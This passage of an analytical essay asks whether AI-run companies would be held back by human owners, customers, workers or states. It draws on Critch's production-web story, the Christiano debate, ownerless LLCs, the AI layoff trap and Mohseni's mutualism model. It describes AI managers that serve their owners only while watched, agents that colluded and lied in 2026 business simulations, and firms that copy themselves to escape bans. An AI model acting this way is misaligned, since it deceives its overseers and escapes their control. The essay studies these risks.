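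But the individual tasks that lead to a catastrophe seldom look harmful. At the solvent company, one agent might order chemicals, another might book tankers, and a third might summarise a toxicology report. A rule against helping with mass killing does no good if no agent can tell that it is helping. In the consultancy experiment by Shen and colleagues, the agents that raised ethical concerns were those with broad roles. Human employees can also miss the larger purpose of their work, but they talk to each other, read the news and stay long enough to wonder where the tankers are going. Companies could give agents a similar view of the whole business if they chose to.

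The companies that most need restraint may not want it. In the consultancy, teams with a larger share of agents given benign instructions, rather than instructions to ignore ethics, produced proposals that were more ethical but scored lower as business. An employer who wants to screen out job applicants with inconvenient principles has to guess, and people can change their minds after he hires them. With AI staff, he can try ten models on the same task and keep the one that objects least. If nine developers train their models to refuse and the tenth doesn't, he can use the tenth developer's model. He could also download a publicly available model and retrain it himself.

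Such a company would have direct alignment without social alignment. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AI-run corporations that ruthlessly maximise their shareholders' profits. Perfectly obedient staff would be the most dangerous kind for a misaligned company to have. The AI's trained values can restrain such a company only if its managers can't remove them or buy a model without them, which depends on what developers will sell and what the law lets companies use.

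## Whether human owners could hold the limit by themselves

If AI agents did all of a company's work and management, its human shareholders would still breathe the same air as everyone else. They would keep their legal powers to elect the board, vote on proposals and sell their shares. Shareholders have seldom used these powers to restrain a company, partly because they rarely know what it is doing. If the AI managers were obedient, shareholders might not need to know much, because they could tell the managers not to poison them.

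### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch, the researcher who thinks some of his colleagues would accept human extinction, doubts that human owners could hold the limit by themselves. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he tells a story in which everyone dies even though companies keep their human boards long after automating everything else.

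It begins with software called a management assistant, which reads a company's accounts and messages and suggests more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that it can run their staff directly and even settle quarrels. Companies that use it pull ahead, so their competitors have to adopt it too, and some of them replace their chief executives with it.

The most automated companies make deals faster than people can, and they increasingly trade with one another. One of them develops a version of the software that can do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

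At this point most people are pleased, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But nobody knows exactly what the companies are aiming at. Each seems to maximise production in its own industry, but its real goals lie in a huge network of numbers that developers tuned early on for good business results. Banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. The board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or just keeping it happy. Bringing a legal case against the companies is also hard, because American competition law is mainly concerned with whether consumers are worse off, and consumers have never had so much.

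Eventually everyone realises that the companies' goals don't include keeping people alive. By then the factories are well defended and people depend on them for their basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The companies no longer have to keep people happy, and do less and less for them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines don't need, dwindle until humans can no longer survive.

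Critch retells the story with some details changed. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But the companies move to countries with looser rules, whose economies boom, and stricter countries then relax their own rules. Each version ends the same way. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning that the outcome hardly depends on who carries out which step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there if one person wanders off or another takes the lead. In the story, competition to produce more pushes the companies toward the same outcome, so shutting down any one of them would achieve little.

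### Christiano's objection and Critch's answer

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, asked in the comments under the post why the shareholders do so badly. He agreed that competition would push companies to automate and to reinvest almost everything they earn, but argued that a company that served its shareholders would do the same and then use the proceeds for their benefit. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI managers would work as hard to secure them as they had to build factories. An AI chief executive who saw the disaster coming would also explain it to the board.

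Critch answered that the board would already have given up those conversations. In his account, the AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly and adjusts its plans to what the members want. But the meetings slow the company down, and if its competitors can agree a contract in a minute, it will lose most contracts by waiting a week for its board. So the board tells the AI to go ahead without checking, and insists even after the AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like the others to slow down, but none manages to strike a deal, and competition law may make it harder to try.

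Critch also objected to treating alignment as all-or-nothing. A system that gets 9,999 decisions in 10,000 right is almost certain to make at least one mistake in a million decisions. This point is weaker than it looks, because the system would make about a hundred mistakes, which a company can survive if someone notices and corrects them. The danger comes if the mistakes all err in the same direction or if nobody is checking.

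Christiano replied that Critch's AI chief executive was a clear example of misalignment, because it does what the owners want only while they can check, even though it understands that its other actions will kill them. They disagreed partly about words, and Critch was willing to call such companies misaligned. But they also disagreed about how much a company would gain by neglecting its owners.

Christiano thought a company would gain very little by no longer providing for its owners. Suppose most companies reinvest 99% of their income, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on keeping its owners safe and comfortable. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000 times larger, that company's share would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to what each company reinvests, the fall is closer to a third. Either way, the company would be thousands of times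 richer than when it started, and a small part of its income would feed its shareholders many times over.

Critch thought the advantage would matter most early on, while people were still handing over control. He imagined two countries that both want to preserve human values. One gradually develops a business culture focused only on efficiency. The change is too slow to alarm anyone, but it makes the country more productive, and the other country copies it to avoid falling behind. By the time the leaders of either country are worried, they have little power to reverse the change.

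Christiano asked why people who cared only about power would get ahead when people who cared about human flourishing could invest just as much. He also asked for an example of how the efficient businesses would work together against everyone else. American and Chinese manufacturers are competitors, and an American firm that gave its methods away to Chinese firms would lose money. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other lower prices, but no one in the discussion gave a detailed example of how such deals would grow into control of both countries.

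Carl Shulman, another researcher, thought governments would step in. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together produced about 40% of the world's economic output, and they had been willing to regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons than human extinction. Their leaders' AI advisers, if honest, would warn them that they and everyone else in their countries were about to die. Shulman expected the leaders to respond out of fear for themselves, as they have to the danger of nuclear war, rather than as they have to climate change. This is the argument from stake again, applied to the heads of a few powerful states instead of a company's directors. It is more convincing for states because a handful of governments can make a deal and force companies to obey it.

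Critch was less confident, and put the chance at 10% or more that competition between two or more cultures would erode their control over AI this century until humans died out. He put the chance of a single AI system or group taking over the world at only about 3%. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks, but he found it hard to see how competition between company boards could kill everyone unless AI systems were badly failing the people they worked for.

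Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, thought the story needed failures of both alignment and cooperation, and that fixing either would make it implausible. Critch agreed. He and Christiano still disagreed about which failure more research would do most to prevent. Christiano expected more from making each AI system do what its owner wants, and Critch from helping companies and countries reach agreements.

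Christiano's objection relies on the owners, so it has to assume that AI managers serve them even when nobody is checking, and that developers can achieve this before companies hand over control. Critch has to assume that competition stays fierce for years, that boards accept managers who are only roughly loyal, and that governments either don't notice or can't agree. Neither set of assumptions is far-fetched. In 2026 tests, AI agents colluded and lied in simulated businesses, so we can't take the loyalty of AI managers for granted. But those agents were mostly trying to make money for the business they ran, which is a different failure from letting its owners suffocate.

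### What loyal managers would still leave undone

Even perfectly loyal managers could harm their company's owners because of the free-rider problem. Suppose a company has 100,000 shareholders, each with an equal stake and no shares in other companies. It can make $10 million from a process that does one dollar of harm to each of the world's eight billion people. Each shareholder gains $100 and loses $1, so a loyal manager goes ahead. If a thousand such companies do the same, each shareholder still gains $100 but loses $1,000, ending up $900 worse off.

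A company can buy farmland and feed its own shareholders whatever other companies do, but it can't keep the atmosphere breathable by itself. Christiano's objection is therefore strongest for resources that people can own. To protect the oxygen supply, the loyal AI managers he describes would have to bargain with one another. They might be good at it, since they would all be working for people who need oxygen, and he expected AI systems acting for humans to look for treaties. But he agreed with Critch that a system that serves its owner well isn't automatically good at bargaining.

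Feeding the shareholders also does nothing for most of the world's population, who own no shares. If farmland ran short, loyal managers might buy up what was left for their owners. This would be a success in Christiano's narrow sense, since he was only asking why the owners in particular would die. Keeping the owners alive helps everyone else mainly when the owners can't be saved separately.

### Share price and shareholder welfare

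Christiano assumed that companies aim to benefit their shareholders. In a comment on the same debate, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, pointed out that companies instead try to raise the value of their shares, which may harm the people who hold them. A company might raise its share price by poisoning its shareholders, by locking them in as customers and then overcharging them, or by ruining another company whose shares they also own.

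Suppose a woman owns $10,000 of shares in a pesticide company whose waste gets into her well. If the savings on waste disposal raise the share price by 5%, she gains $500. If she then spends $2,000 on a water filter and doctors, she is $1,500 worse off, but the company's managers can truthfully report that they created value for her as a shareholder. An AI manager trained to raise the share price would have done what it was trained to do.

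Hart and Zingales, who described how takeovers can push decent companies towards harm, argue in *Companies should maximize shareholder welfare not market value* that managers should pursue what their shareholders want. Shareholders are ordinary people who care about more than money. Hart and Zingales reason that someone who would pay $100 to prevent $120 of pollution would presumably want a company she owns to do the same.

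The economist Milton Friedman thought that companies should make money and leave shareholders to spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales agree when a company is simply giving to charity, because shareholders can do that themselves. But a company can often prevent harm more cheaply than anyone can repair it, and some harm is beyond repair. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. Shareholders who are worried about shootings might do more good by stopping the sales than by giving their share of the profit to a gun control campaign. Similarly, if a company is using up the world's oxygen, its shareholders can't buy the oxygen back with their dividends.

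In their model, a shareholder who is voting on a company's policy prefers the clean option if:

*π*(clean) > *π*(dirty) − *λ* × *d*

Here *π* is the company's profit, *d* is the damage to other people, and *λ* is the weight the shareholder gives that damage, from 0 (completely selfish) to 1 (counting it in full). Suppose the clean option makes $100 and the dirty one makes $150 but does $60 of damage. The clean option is better for society, because $150 minus $60 is only $90. A shareholder will vote for it if *λ* is more than five sixths. If the damage were $500, a *λ* of just over a tenth would be enough, so shareholders who care only a little about strangers would still vote against a catastrophe.

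The model leaves out any damage to the shareholders themselves, so they hold back only out of concern for others. It also assumes that they feel responsible for how they vote. Hart and Zingales think people who would vote for the clean option may still be happy to own shares in a dirty company if nobody asks them to vote. Owners who had handed everything over to AI managers would seldom have to feel responsible for what their company did.

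In this model, fierce competition can make it cheaper for shareholders to avoid doing harm, because they have less profit to give up. Suppose a company can make 100 units at a cost of $4 each if it is dirty or $6 if it is clean, and being dirty does $300 of damage. At a price of $10, going clean costs the shareholders $200, so they vote for it only if *λ* is above two thirds. If dirty competitors push the price down to $5, the clean method loses money, and the only clean choice is to close. Closing costs $100 in lost profit, so a *λ* above one third is enough.

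But this won't save the people in Critch's story if another company takes over the customers of the one that closes. Hart and Zingales acknowledge that when a company has a single dirty rival, going clean may give the rival the whole market, and the rival may do even more damage. They leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that somebody else would do anyway.

Their remedy is to let shareholders vote on company policy. Critch's boards would presumably find this too slow, but AI might speed it up. A shareholder's AI assistant could read a thousand proposals a day and vote as she would. This assumes the assistant would be loyal to her when she wasn't checking, the same assumption Christiano makes about managers.

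Existing law gives managers more freedom than some of them admit. When the drug company Turing raised the price of a medicine fifty-fold, its former chief executive, Martin Shkreli, said Delaware law required him to maximise shareholders' financial returns. Hart and Zingales think he was wrong and could have kept the price down without fear of a lawsuit. But they also write in *The New Corporate Governance* that court rulings have helped to keep share value as the standard despite its economic weaknesses. A developer training an AI manager would be tempted to use share value too, because share prices are easy to look up and nobody publishes a daily figure for shareholders' welfare.

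In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander imagines a company with robot workers and a superintelligent program in charge, and asks whether it would destroy South America to make money. He thinks it might, depending on how it understood its instructions. Many of its shareholders would probably die, but the program's goal would be to "maximize shareholder value", not to keep the shareholders alive. The program might even destroy humanity if other automated companies would take over as investors.

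The example sounds absurd because a human manager told to maximise shareholder value would understand that the shareholders want to live. Today's AI models understand that too, and would say so if asked. But Alexander's program could understand it and still pursue a higher share price, if its training had rewarded that. In practice, destroying a continent would wreck the company's share price, since shares are worth something only if there are customers and courts. The program would give no weight to the owners' deaths in themselves, so the owners would be safe only while killing them would lower the share price.

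Alexander doesn't expect the future to look like this, because he thinks superintelligence would transform the world before anyone built a whole economy around it. He also thinks humans should remain the "stockholders of last resort". Even if one automated company owns another, which owns a third, people must have put up the original money. But if a chain had a hundred companies, and each slightly misjudged what its owner wanted, the last could do something no human asked for. If each passed on 99% of its owner's wishes, about 37% of the original wishes would reach the last company.

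### Companies with no human owners

A company might also have no human owners, even indirectly. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in two articles in 2014 and 2015 that American law already lets people create an ownerless firm. His method uses limited liability companies, or LLCs, a flexible kind of company whose owners are called members. A contract called the operating agreement sets out how an LLC makes decisions, and Bayern's version would require the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.

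The difficulty is that an LLC normally needs a member. Bayern thought that two important LLC laws allow a company to carry on without one, but the lawyer Matthew Scherer objected that they allow this only for short periods. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, also doubts Bayern's reading but accepts another of his methods, which has three steps:

1. A person sets up two LLCs, A and B, with operating agreements that put the software in control.
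2. She makes A a member of B, and B a member of A.
3. She withdraws from both.

Each company now has exactly one member, the other company, so the rules about companies without members don't apply. The software runs both companies. It still isn't a person in law, but it has the use of two legal persons with all the usual rights of companies, including the right to spend money on political campaigns. It can also pay people to do whatever it can't do itself. Bayern's example is a vending machine business whose software hires someone to install each machine, checks that the work is done and pays in bitcoin.

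LoPucki, also a law professor, expects people to create such firms for several reasons. A rich man might want his fortune to keep promoting his political views after his death. Others might be curious, or want to fund terrorism. Some would want to avoid blame. If someone tells the software to maximise profit, gives up control and later learns that it has committed a crime, prosecutors may be unable to prove that she intended the crime.

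LoPucki thinks owning a company would make software more dangerous by giving it a respectable identity. A program that extorts money by locking people's files can collect the ransom in bitcoin, but without an identity it can't easily rent an office, open a bank account or sue anyone. It could pretend to be a human, but somebody might find out. A company is a real legal person, and people are used to dealing with companies through representatives who change over time.

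LoPucki gives three reasons to fear an ownerless firm more than a company that uses the same software under human control. It would be more ruthless, because it would have no sympathy for people unless someone had programmed it to have some, while even the least scrupulous human would stop somewhere. It would be harder to deter, because it would have no body to imprison and no friends or relatives to be ashamed of it. It could also copy itself. If ten countries were each 90% likely to ban such firms, a firm with a copy in each country would have one surviving copy on average. If the countries decided independently, the chance that at least one copy survived would be 65%.

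Bayern saw little extra danger, because software can already do nearly all of this with the help of one willing person who owns the company and lets the software run it. LoPucki answers that this person might have second thoughts or go to prison. How much protection that offers depends on the person. An owner who never looks at what the software does is hardly different from no owner, and among eight billion people, someone like that can probably be found. But even a careless owner may read about a scandal and shut the software down, and a prosecutor can contact the owner.

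The claim about ruthlessness also looks less certain than it did in 2018. A firm run by a model trained to refuse harmful requests might behave better than a firm run by a bad man, though whoever sets it up can choose a model that doesn't refuse. LoPucki thinks nobody could deter such a firm from its goals, but accepts that it might change its methods. Software designed only to make a profit will obey the law if a crime would earn $1 million but would probably bring a $10 million fine. But it could avoid the fine by first moving its money to another company and letting the one that committed the crime go bankrupt, as human owners sometimes do.

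Critch's fastest version of the production web begins with ownerless firms. An imaginary company releases free software for making deals, and within two months dozens of self-running organisations are using it. After a year they are building 100,000 free houses a day, and most people are delighted. The organisations then cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Because they are generous at first, people would find it hard to tell a benevolent ownerless firm from a dangerous one.

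### The law in 2026

American states have begun to pass laws against AI personhood, though mostly without companies in mind. Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* counts Tennessee as a fourth, but in June 2026 The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* listed Tennessee's bill as pending, along with bills in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March.

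Much of the argument about these laws is about whether AI could be conscious or deserve rights. A ban on AI personhood doesn't obviously prevent Bayern's arrangement, because he never asks a court to treat software as a person. The legal persons in his arrangement are the two LLCs, a type of company every state recognises.

Some newer bills come closer to addressing the problem. A bill in the Ohio Legislature and the Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* would both bar AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers. Either would make it harder to put software openly in charge, even of a company with human owners. But a company could appoint a human manager who signs whatever the software recommends, and a rule about job titles would catch that only if somebody checked who was really making the decisions.

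Nobody can be sure what a court would do with Bayern's two companies. Some critics expect judges to find a way to block them, out of fear of robots or because the law exists to serve people. Bayern rejects these objections in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). He has also worked with other lawyers on versions of the method for English, German and Swiss law.

Officials might not even know that such a firm existed. In 2018 most American states didn't ask who owned or controlled a new company, and LoPucki wrote that a bill in Congress to make companies name the people behind them had little chance of passing. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

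State bans also have limited reach, because a company can generally register in one state and do business in another, and the state where it registers usually decides how it must be run. LoPucki adds that states and small countries compete to register companies, since registration fees can be a large part of their income. In 2004, these fees made up 27% of Delaware's budget. If Ohio banned software from managing companies, someone could register Bayern's pair in a state without a ban and still put vending machines in Cleveland.

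## The need for customers, workers and working states

A vending machine firm of the kind Bayern describes would have no owner who could die from harm it caused. But it would still need people to buy its snacks and repair its machines, and a bank and a court to treat it as a real business. This dependence can restrain a company even if nobody in it cares about anything. How far it protects people depends on which people the company needs and whether AI could replace them.

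### What companies get from people

People buy most of what companies produce and do most of the work of producing it. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of American output and payments for labour at around 60%. They think this largely explains why the economy seems to meet people's needs. For example, a café sells coffee to a nurse because she has money, and she has money because a hospital needs her work.

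They describe the 60% figure as remarkably stable for over a century, but other measures have fallen. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reports that labour's share of the income of American businesses outside farming fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. It fell again to 52.8% the next quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of all income earned in the country, stood at 49.6% in the third quarter. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. These measures count different kinds of income, so we can't compare them directly with the 60% figure.

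AI probably explains little of this so far. Labour's share had dropped below 60% by 2010, long before companies had AI that could usefully do workers' jobs. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the economy's recent productivity gains also predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

Companies depend on people's money and work, so they depend on some people more than others. A household that spends €100,000 a year matters ten times as much to sellers as one that spends €10,000. If the world's subsistence farmers vanished, most large companies' sales would hardly change. Even at its strongest, this dependence leaves many of the world's poorest people unprotected.

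### Why companies need states

A furniture maker can leave its timber in a warehouse overnight because the police would arrest a thief. It can send £50,000 of tables to a shop that promises to pay in sixty days because a court would make the shop pay. It accepts pounds because its suppliers, its staff and the tax office will accept them. The company exists only in law. Without courts that recognise companies, its shares would be worthless, and Bayern's ownerless firm would be a program that held some passwords but had no legal rights.

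States in turn need people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have relied on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, and on most people obeying the law without being forced to. They argue that the need for educated workers and willing soldiers helped persuade governments to pay for schools and extend the vote. Governments that depend on oil revenue need their citizens less, because a ruler with oil money can do without most people's taxes and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, many more governments would be in this position.

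Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, but it was one long before it found the oil in 1969. Its experience suggests that good institutions can outlast a government's need for its taxpayers, at least for several decades. It doesn't show whether they would also outlast the need for soldiers and officials, because Norway still needs both.

Governments could tax AI companies and share out the money, which would keep people fed and companies supplied with customers. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this moves the problem to the state, because people would depend for their income on a government that no longer depended on their taxes.

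A company also doesn't necessarily need a working state where it operates. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, and the country had no effective central government for about twenty years. War and famine killed hundreds of thousands of people in the early 1990s. Yet telephone companies prospered, and by the early 2000s Somalis could make some of the cheapest international calls in Africa. The companies hired armed guards in place of police and asked clan elders to settle disputes. They relied on other countries for much of the rest, using US dollars, foreign equipment and banks in Dubai. Some traders even profited from the lack of a central bank by having Somali banknotes printed abroad.

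The phone companies didn't cause the collapse, and they gave Somalis a service they badly needed. But if a useful company can do well in a failed state, so can a harmful one. A mining company that bribes a poor country's officials and arms its militias still needs some working states, but it can choose which ones, for example by keeping its money and settling its disputes in London.

### Why one company won't protect everyone's customers

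Suppose a lender's reckless loans ruin 10,000 households, each of which then spends €20,000 less a year. Shops, landlords and other businesses together lose €200 million a year in sales. If the lender receives one euro in every thousand that households spend, its own sales fall by €200,000 a year. It will make the loans if it expects to earn more than that from them, even though businesses as a whole lose a thousand times as much. This is the same free-rider problem, with lost sales as the shared loss.

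Henry Ford could not have recouped the first-year cost of his 1914 pay raise by selling cars to his own workers, although people often credit him with creating customers this way. In January 1914 he roughly doubled their pay to $5 a day, which he expected to cost the company about $10 million over the year. He had around 14,000 workers, and a Model T cost about $500. Even if every worker had bought a new car that year, the company would have taken in only about $7 million, before the cost of building the cars.

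Ford had a better reason to raise wages, because his workers kept leaving. In 1913 the company had to hire more than 50,000 people to keep 14,000 jobs filled. A company bears most of the cost when mistreated staff leave, but it shares the sales lost to customers' poverty with every other seller. Dependence on workers therefore restrains a single company much more than dependence on customers does, and AI would replace workers before it replaced customers.

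### Layoffs that shrink everyone's market

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) ask whether companies would stop replacing workers with AI if they could all see that doing so was destroying their own market. In their model, several identical companies make up an industry, and each decides how many of its tasks to hand to AI.

Suppose a company pays a worker $100 for a task that AI can do for $30. The company saves $70 by switching. The worker finds other work or benefits worth $30, and so is $70 poorer. If workers spend half their income on this industry's products, the industry loses $35 in sales.

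The company that laid off the worker keeps the whole $70, but the lost sales fall on every company in the industry. If there are seven, each loses $5. Adapting AI to a task also costs money, and the cost rises as a company moves on to tasks that suit AI less well. Each company therefore keeps automating until:

cost of adapting AI to the next task = saving − (lost sales ÷ number of companies)

In this case the right-hand side is $70 − $5, or $65. If the seven companies decided together, they would count all $35 of lost sales and stop automating when the cost reached $35. If the cost rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest, companies acting separately automate 65% of their tasks, but each would make the most profit if they all stopped at 35%.

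If each company had 1,000 such tasks and automated 35% of them, each would make $6,125 more profit than with no automation. If each automated 65%, the increase would be only $1,625. With a very large number of companies, each would automate 70% of its tasks and gain nothing, because the lost sales and the cost of adapting the AI would cancel out its savings on wages.

The companies can foresee all this, but each still earns more by going past 35%, whatever the other six do. A promise to stop there would therefore do little unless somebody enforced it. A monopolist would stop at 35% without enforcement because all the lost sales would be its own. In this model, competition makes companies less careful about their customers' incomes, although people usually expect it to make companies treat customers better.

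The companies can even end up worse off than they would be without AI. Suppose the AI costs $80 per task and needs no adapting. Each company switches because it would save $20 and lose only $5 of its own sales by doing so. When all seven switch, each saves $20 per task but loses $35 in sales.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on each automated task would fix the problem. In the first example the tax would be $30, the loss that each layoff imposes on the other six companies. A universal basic income would help people live but wouldn't slow the layoffs. People would receive it whether or not they had jobs, so a company would gain just as much as before from the next layoff. A tax on profits wouldn't slow the layoffs either, because a company that keeps 70% of its profits still wants them to be as large as possible.

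The model covers only one industry at one moment, and its basic version assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spend some, or if wages fall, the gap between 65% and 35% narrows but doesn't usually close. Prices also fall along with spending, so anyone who keeps their income can buy more. The model has no central bank, which in reality would probably cut interest rates if spending dropped sharply. If laid-off workers found better-paid jobs, as many eventually did after earlier waves of automation, each layoff would increase sales and companies would automate too little.

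Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that layoffs on the scale they describe haven't happened. They suggest watching for profits that fall during mass layoffs, a combination that would be hard to explain in other ways. Their result still challenges the expectation that companies will protect people because they need customers, since the companies it describes cause the harm even though they foresee it perfectly and lose profits from it.

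### Companies that sell to one another

A company that loses its human customers could look for non-human ones. *Ascended Economy?* describes a company that makes batteries for electric cars, which people use for things like driving a child to football practice. The company replaces its inventor with a program, then its workers with robots, then its chief executive with a better program. An automated investment fund buys the shares. The company then stops making batteries for family cars and makes them for lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Each change makes business sense, but by the end almost nothing the company does is for people.

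Scott Alexander gives a simple example with two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment. They could keep trading and growing until they filled the universe with steel and robots, even if nobody wanted either.

He doubts that such a loop would arise. The first companies had to sell to people because there were no other customers. Later companies could also sell to earlier ones, so every chain of customers should end with a person. Someone rich could pay to build a closed loop but would have little reason to.

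That leaves accidents, and he mentions a small one. Two booksellers on Amazon each set a program to price a book about fly genetics according to the other's price. One program charged slightly less than its rival and the other charged about 27% more, so each round of changes raised both prices by about a quarter. The price passed $20 million, but no one bought the book, and the loop ended as soon as a person noticed it.

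A loop of real companies might also form without anyone building it. Steelmakers already buy from mines, and mines already buy machines made of steel. Suppose 90% of a steelmaker's output goes into cars and kitchens, and 10% into mining machines. If people lose their incomes and stop buying cars, the steelmaker will shrink, but the part that supplies the mines can carry on. The chain began with human customers, as Alexander says it must, but it can continue without them.

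Whether the remaining companies could survive then depends on engineering. If a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and digs up enough ore for 15 tonnes before it wears out, each generation can have 50% more robots than the last. After 20 generations there would be more than 3,000 times as many. If it digs up enough for only 9 tonnes, the robots will eventually die out unless steel comes from outside the loop. A real loop would also have to produce at least as much as it used of everything else, including electricity, chips and spare parts.

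Human investors might also fund a loop without wanting one. A woman saving for retirement in thirty years may be glad if her companies reinvest everything and sell only to one another, since she expects to be richer when she sells her shares. The loop benefits her on paper, but she won't find out whether it really does until she tries to take something out.

Andrew Critch's *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* defines the *machine economy* as the industries necessary for building and maintaining machines: mining, materials, property, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The *human economy* consists of industries that serve people but not machines, such as health care, farming, education and entertainment. He expects the machine economy to flourish while the human economy languishes, as in his story of the production web.

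At present the machine economy mostly serves the human one. Builders put up houses and hospitals, and freight companies carry food. Critch worries that once AI can do all of the machine economy's work, that economy could support itself, while the human economy would still need machines. For example, a power station run by robots could operate without hospitals, which would still need its electricity.

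In 2024 Critch put the chance that humanity would gradually hand over control in this way, and then die out from pollution, exhausted resources or war, at about 50%. This is a personal forecast, and few researchers would put the chance so high. He doesn't think obedient AI would prevent this outcome, because some of the people giving the orders wouldn't mind it. His remedy is to make the human economy rich enough to lobby for its customers. A large health care industry that can sell only to people has a commercial interest in keeping them alive, and can press governments for laws that do so. Critch has founded a health care company, so he could benefit from the plan. The plan's weakness is the free-rider problem, since each company would prefer to let the others pay for the lobbying.

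Official statistics might not show the machine economy taking over, because output would still rise if companies were building power stations for data centres that designed better power stations. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, use the term *Hollow Economy* for a state in which measured output grows rapidly while people have less and less say. They expect this to happen because AI agents can do far more work than people can check, so more and more of the output only looks like what people asked for.

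Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes for the people left outside. These people might grow richer while their share of the economy shrank, losing influence but living comfortably. Or companies might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Food and housing could then become unaffordable even if films and medicines were almost free.

### How much AI would have to need people

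Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, calculates how far AI could stop needing people before trade no longer protected them. He treats all people as one party and all AI systems as the other. They divide a fixed stock of resources, of which people get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. People's wellbeing is:

*u*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*sx*)

The number *s* measures how much people can do with their resources, and *x* is the share of all resources they hold. Before AI, both were 1, so people's wellbeing was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, *s* rises to 4, and people need only a quarter of the resources for the same wellbeing. Mohseni writes this break-even share as *x*_h, which is 0.25 in this example.

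The AI also needs people to have some minimum share, *x̄*, to keep up the work and infrastructure it relies on. Suppose *x̄* is 0.1. If people get less than that, the AI produces only a fraction *θ* of what it otherwise could from the same resources. This fraction measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can produce nothing without people to 1 if it doesn't need them.

If the AI takes everything, it produces *θ*. If it leaves people a share *x* that is at least the minimum, it produces 1 − *x*. An AI that doesn't care about people will therefore leave them *x* only if 1 − *x* is greater than *θ*. People come out ahead only if *x* is greater than *x*_h. A deal that makes both sides better off exists only if:

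*θ* < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*_h)

The larger of 0.1 and 0.25 is 0.25, so the limit is 0.75. If *θ* is 0.6, the AI gains from any deal that leaves people less than 40% of the resources, and people gain from any share above 25%, so a deal that gives people between 25% and 40% benefits both. If *θ* is 0.8, the AI will give up less than 20%, so no deal can leave people better off than before.

The condition depends only on how much the AI needs people, not on how powerful it is. An AI that is ten times as productive gains ten times as much from working with people, but it also produces ten times as much alone.

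Below the limit, a deal that is good for people is possible but not certain. If the AI is a much stronger bargainer, it may offer people only the 10% needed to keep them working. Their wellbeing would then be about 0.33, roughly half what it was before AI, and they would accept if refusing left them even worse off. In an example where the AI's bargaining power grows with its independence, Mohseni finds that people fall below their old standard of living when *θ* is only about 0.34, although the limit is 0.67.

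An AI's dependence on people protects their lives for longer than it protects their living standards. In the worked example, an AI with a *θ* of 0.8 won't leave people 25%, but it still gains by leaving them 10%, since it keeps 0.9 with their help and 0.8 without. It does better by taking everything only when *θ* passes 0.9.

The AI may also need some people much more than others. If several groups can each supply what it needs, they will undercut one another until they get no more than they would if bargaining failed. In one of Mohseni's calculations, a group that makes up 5% of the population controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as chips. Even if the AI doesn't care about anyone, this group stays better off than before AI until *θ* reaches about 0.92, while everyone else becomes worse off at a much lower *θ*. The chip owners may then be a greater threat to the rest of the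 population than the AI is.

### Objections to the model

Mohseni discusses several reasons for being more hopeful, including an argument by the economics writer Noah Smith. Smith argues that even if AI is better than people at everything, there won't be enough of it to do everything, so people could still find well-paid work. Mohseni replies that this shows only that *θ* is below 1, and that people's work must also be worth more to the AI than the resources they need to live well. Smith allows for an exception if AI and people compete for the same energy.

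Another hopeful argument is that economic growth will reduce the share of resources needed to support people. If *s* rose to 100, people could live as well as before on 1% of the resources, and if *x̄* were no higher than that, the limit would rise to 0.99. This argument is strong while the AI still needs people a little, but once *θ* is 1, even 1% is a loss to an AI that doesn't care about them.

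Partners of very unequal strength sometimes stay together in nature. Our cells contain mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that once lived independently, and people have kept farm animals for thousands of years. Mohseni answers that the stronger partner in these cases still needs the weaker one or controls its breeding. One single-celled organism lost its mitochondria after it gained another way to do their job. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and cars replaced them. Horses survive largely because people are fond of them, not because people depend on them.

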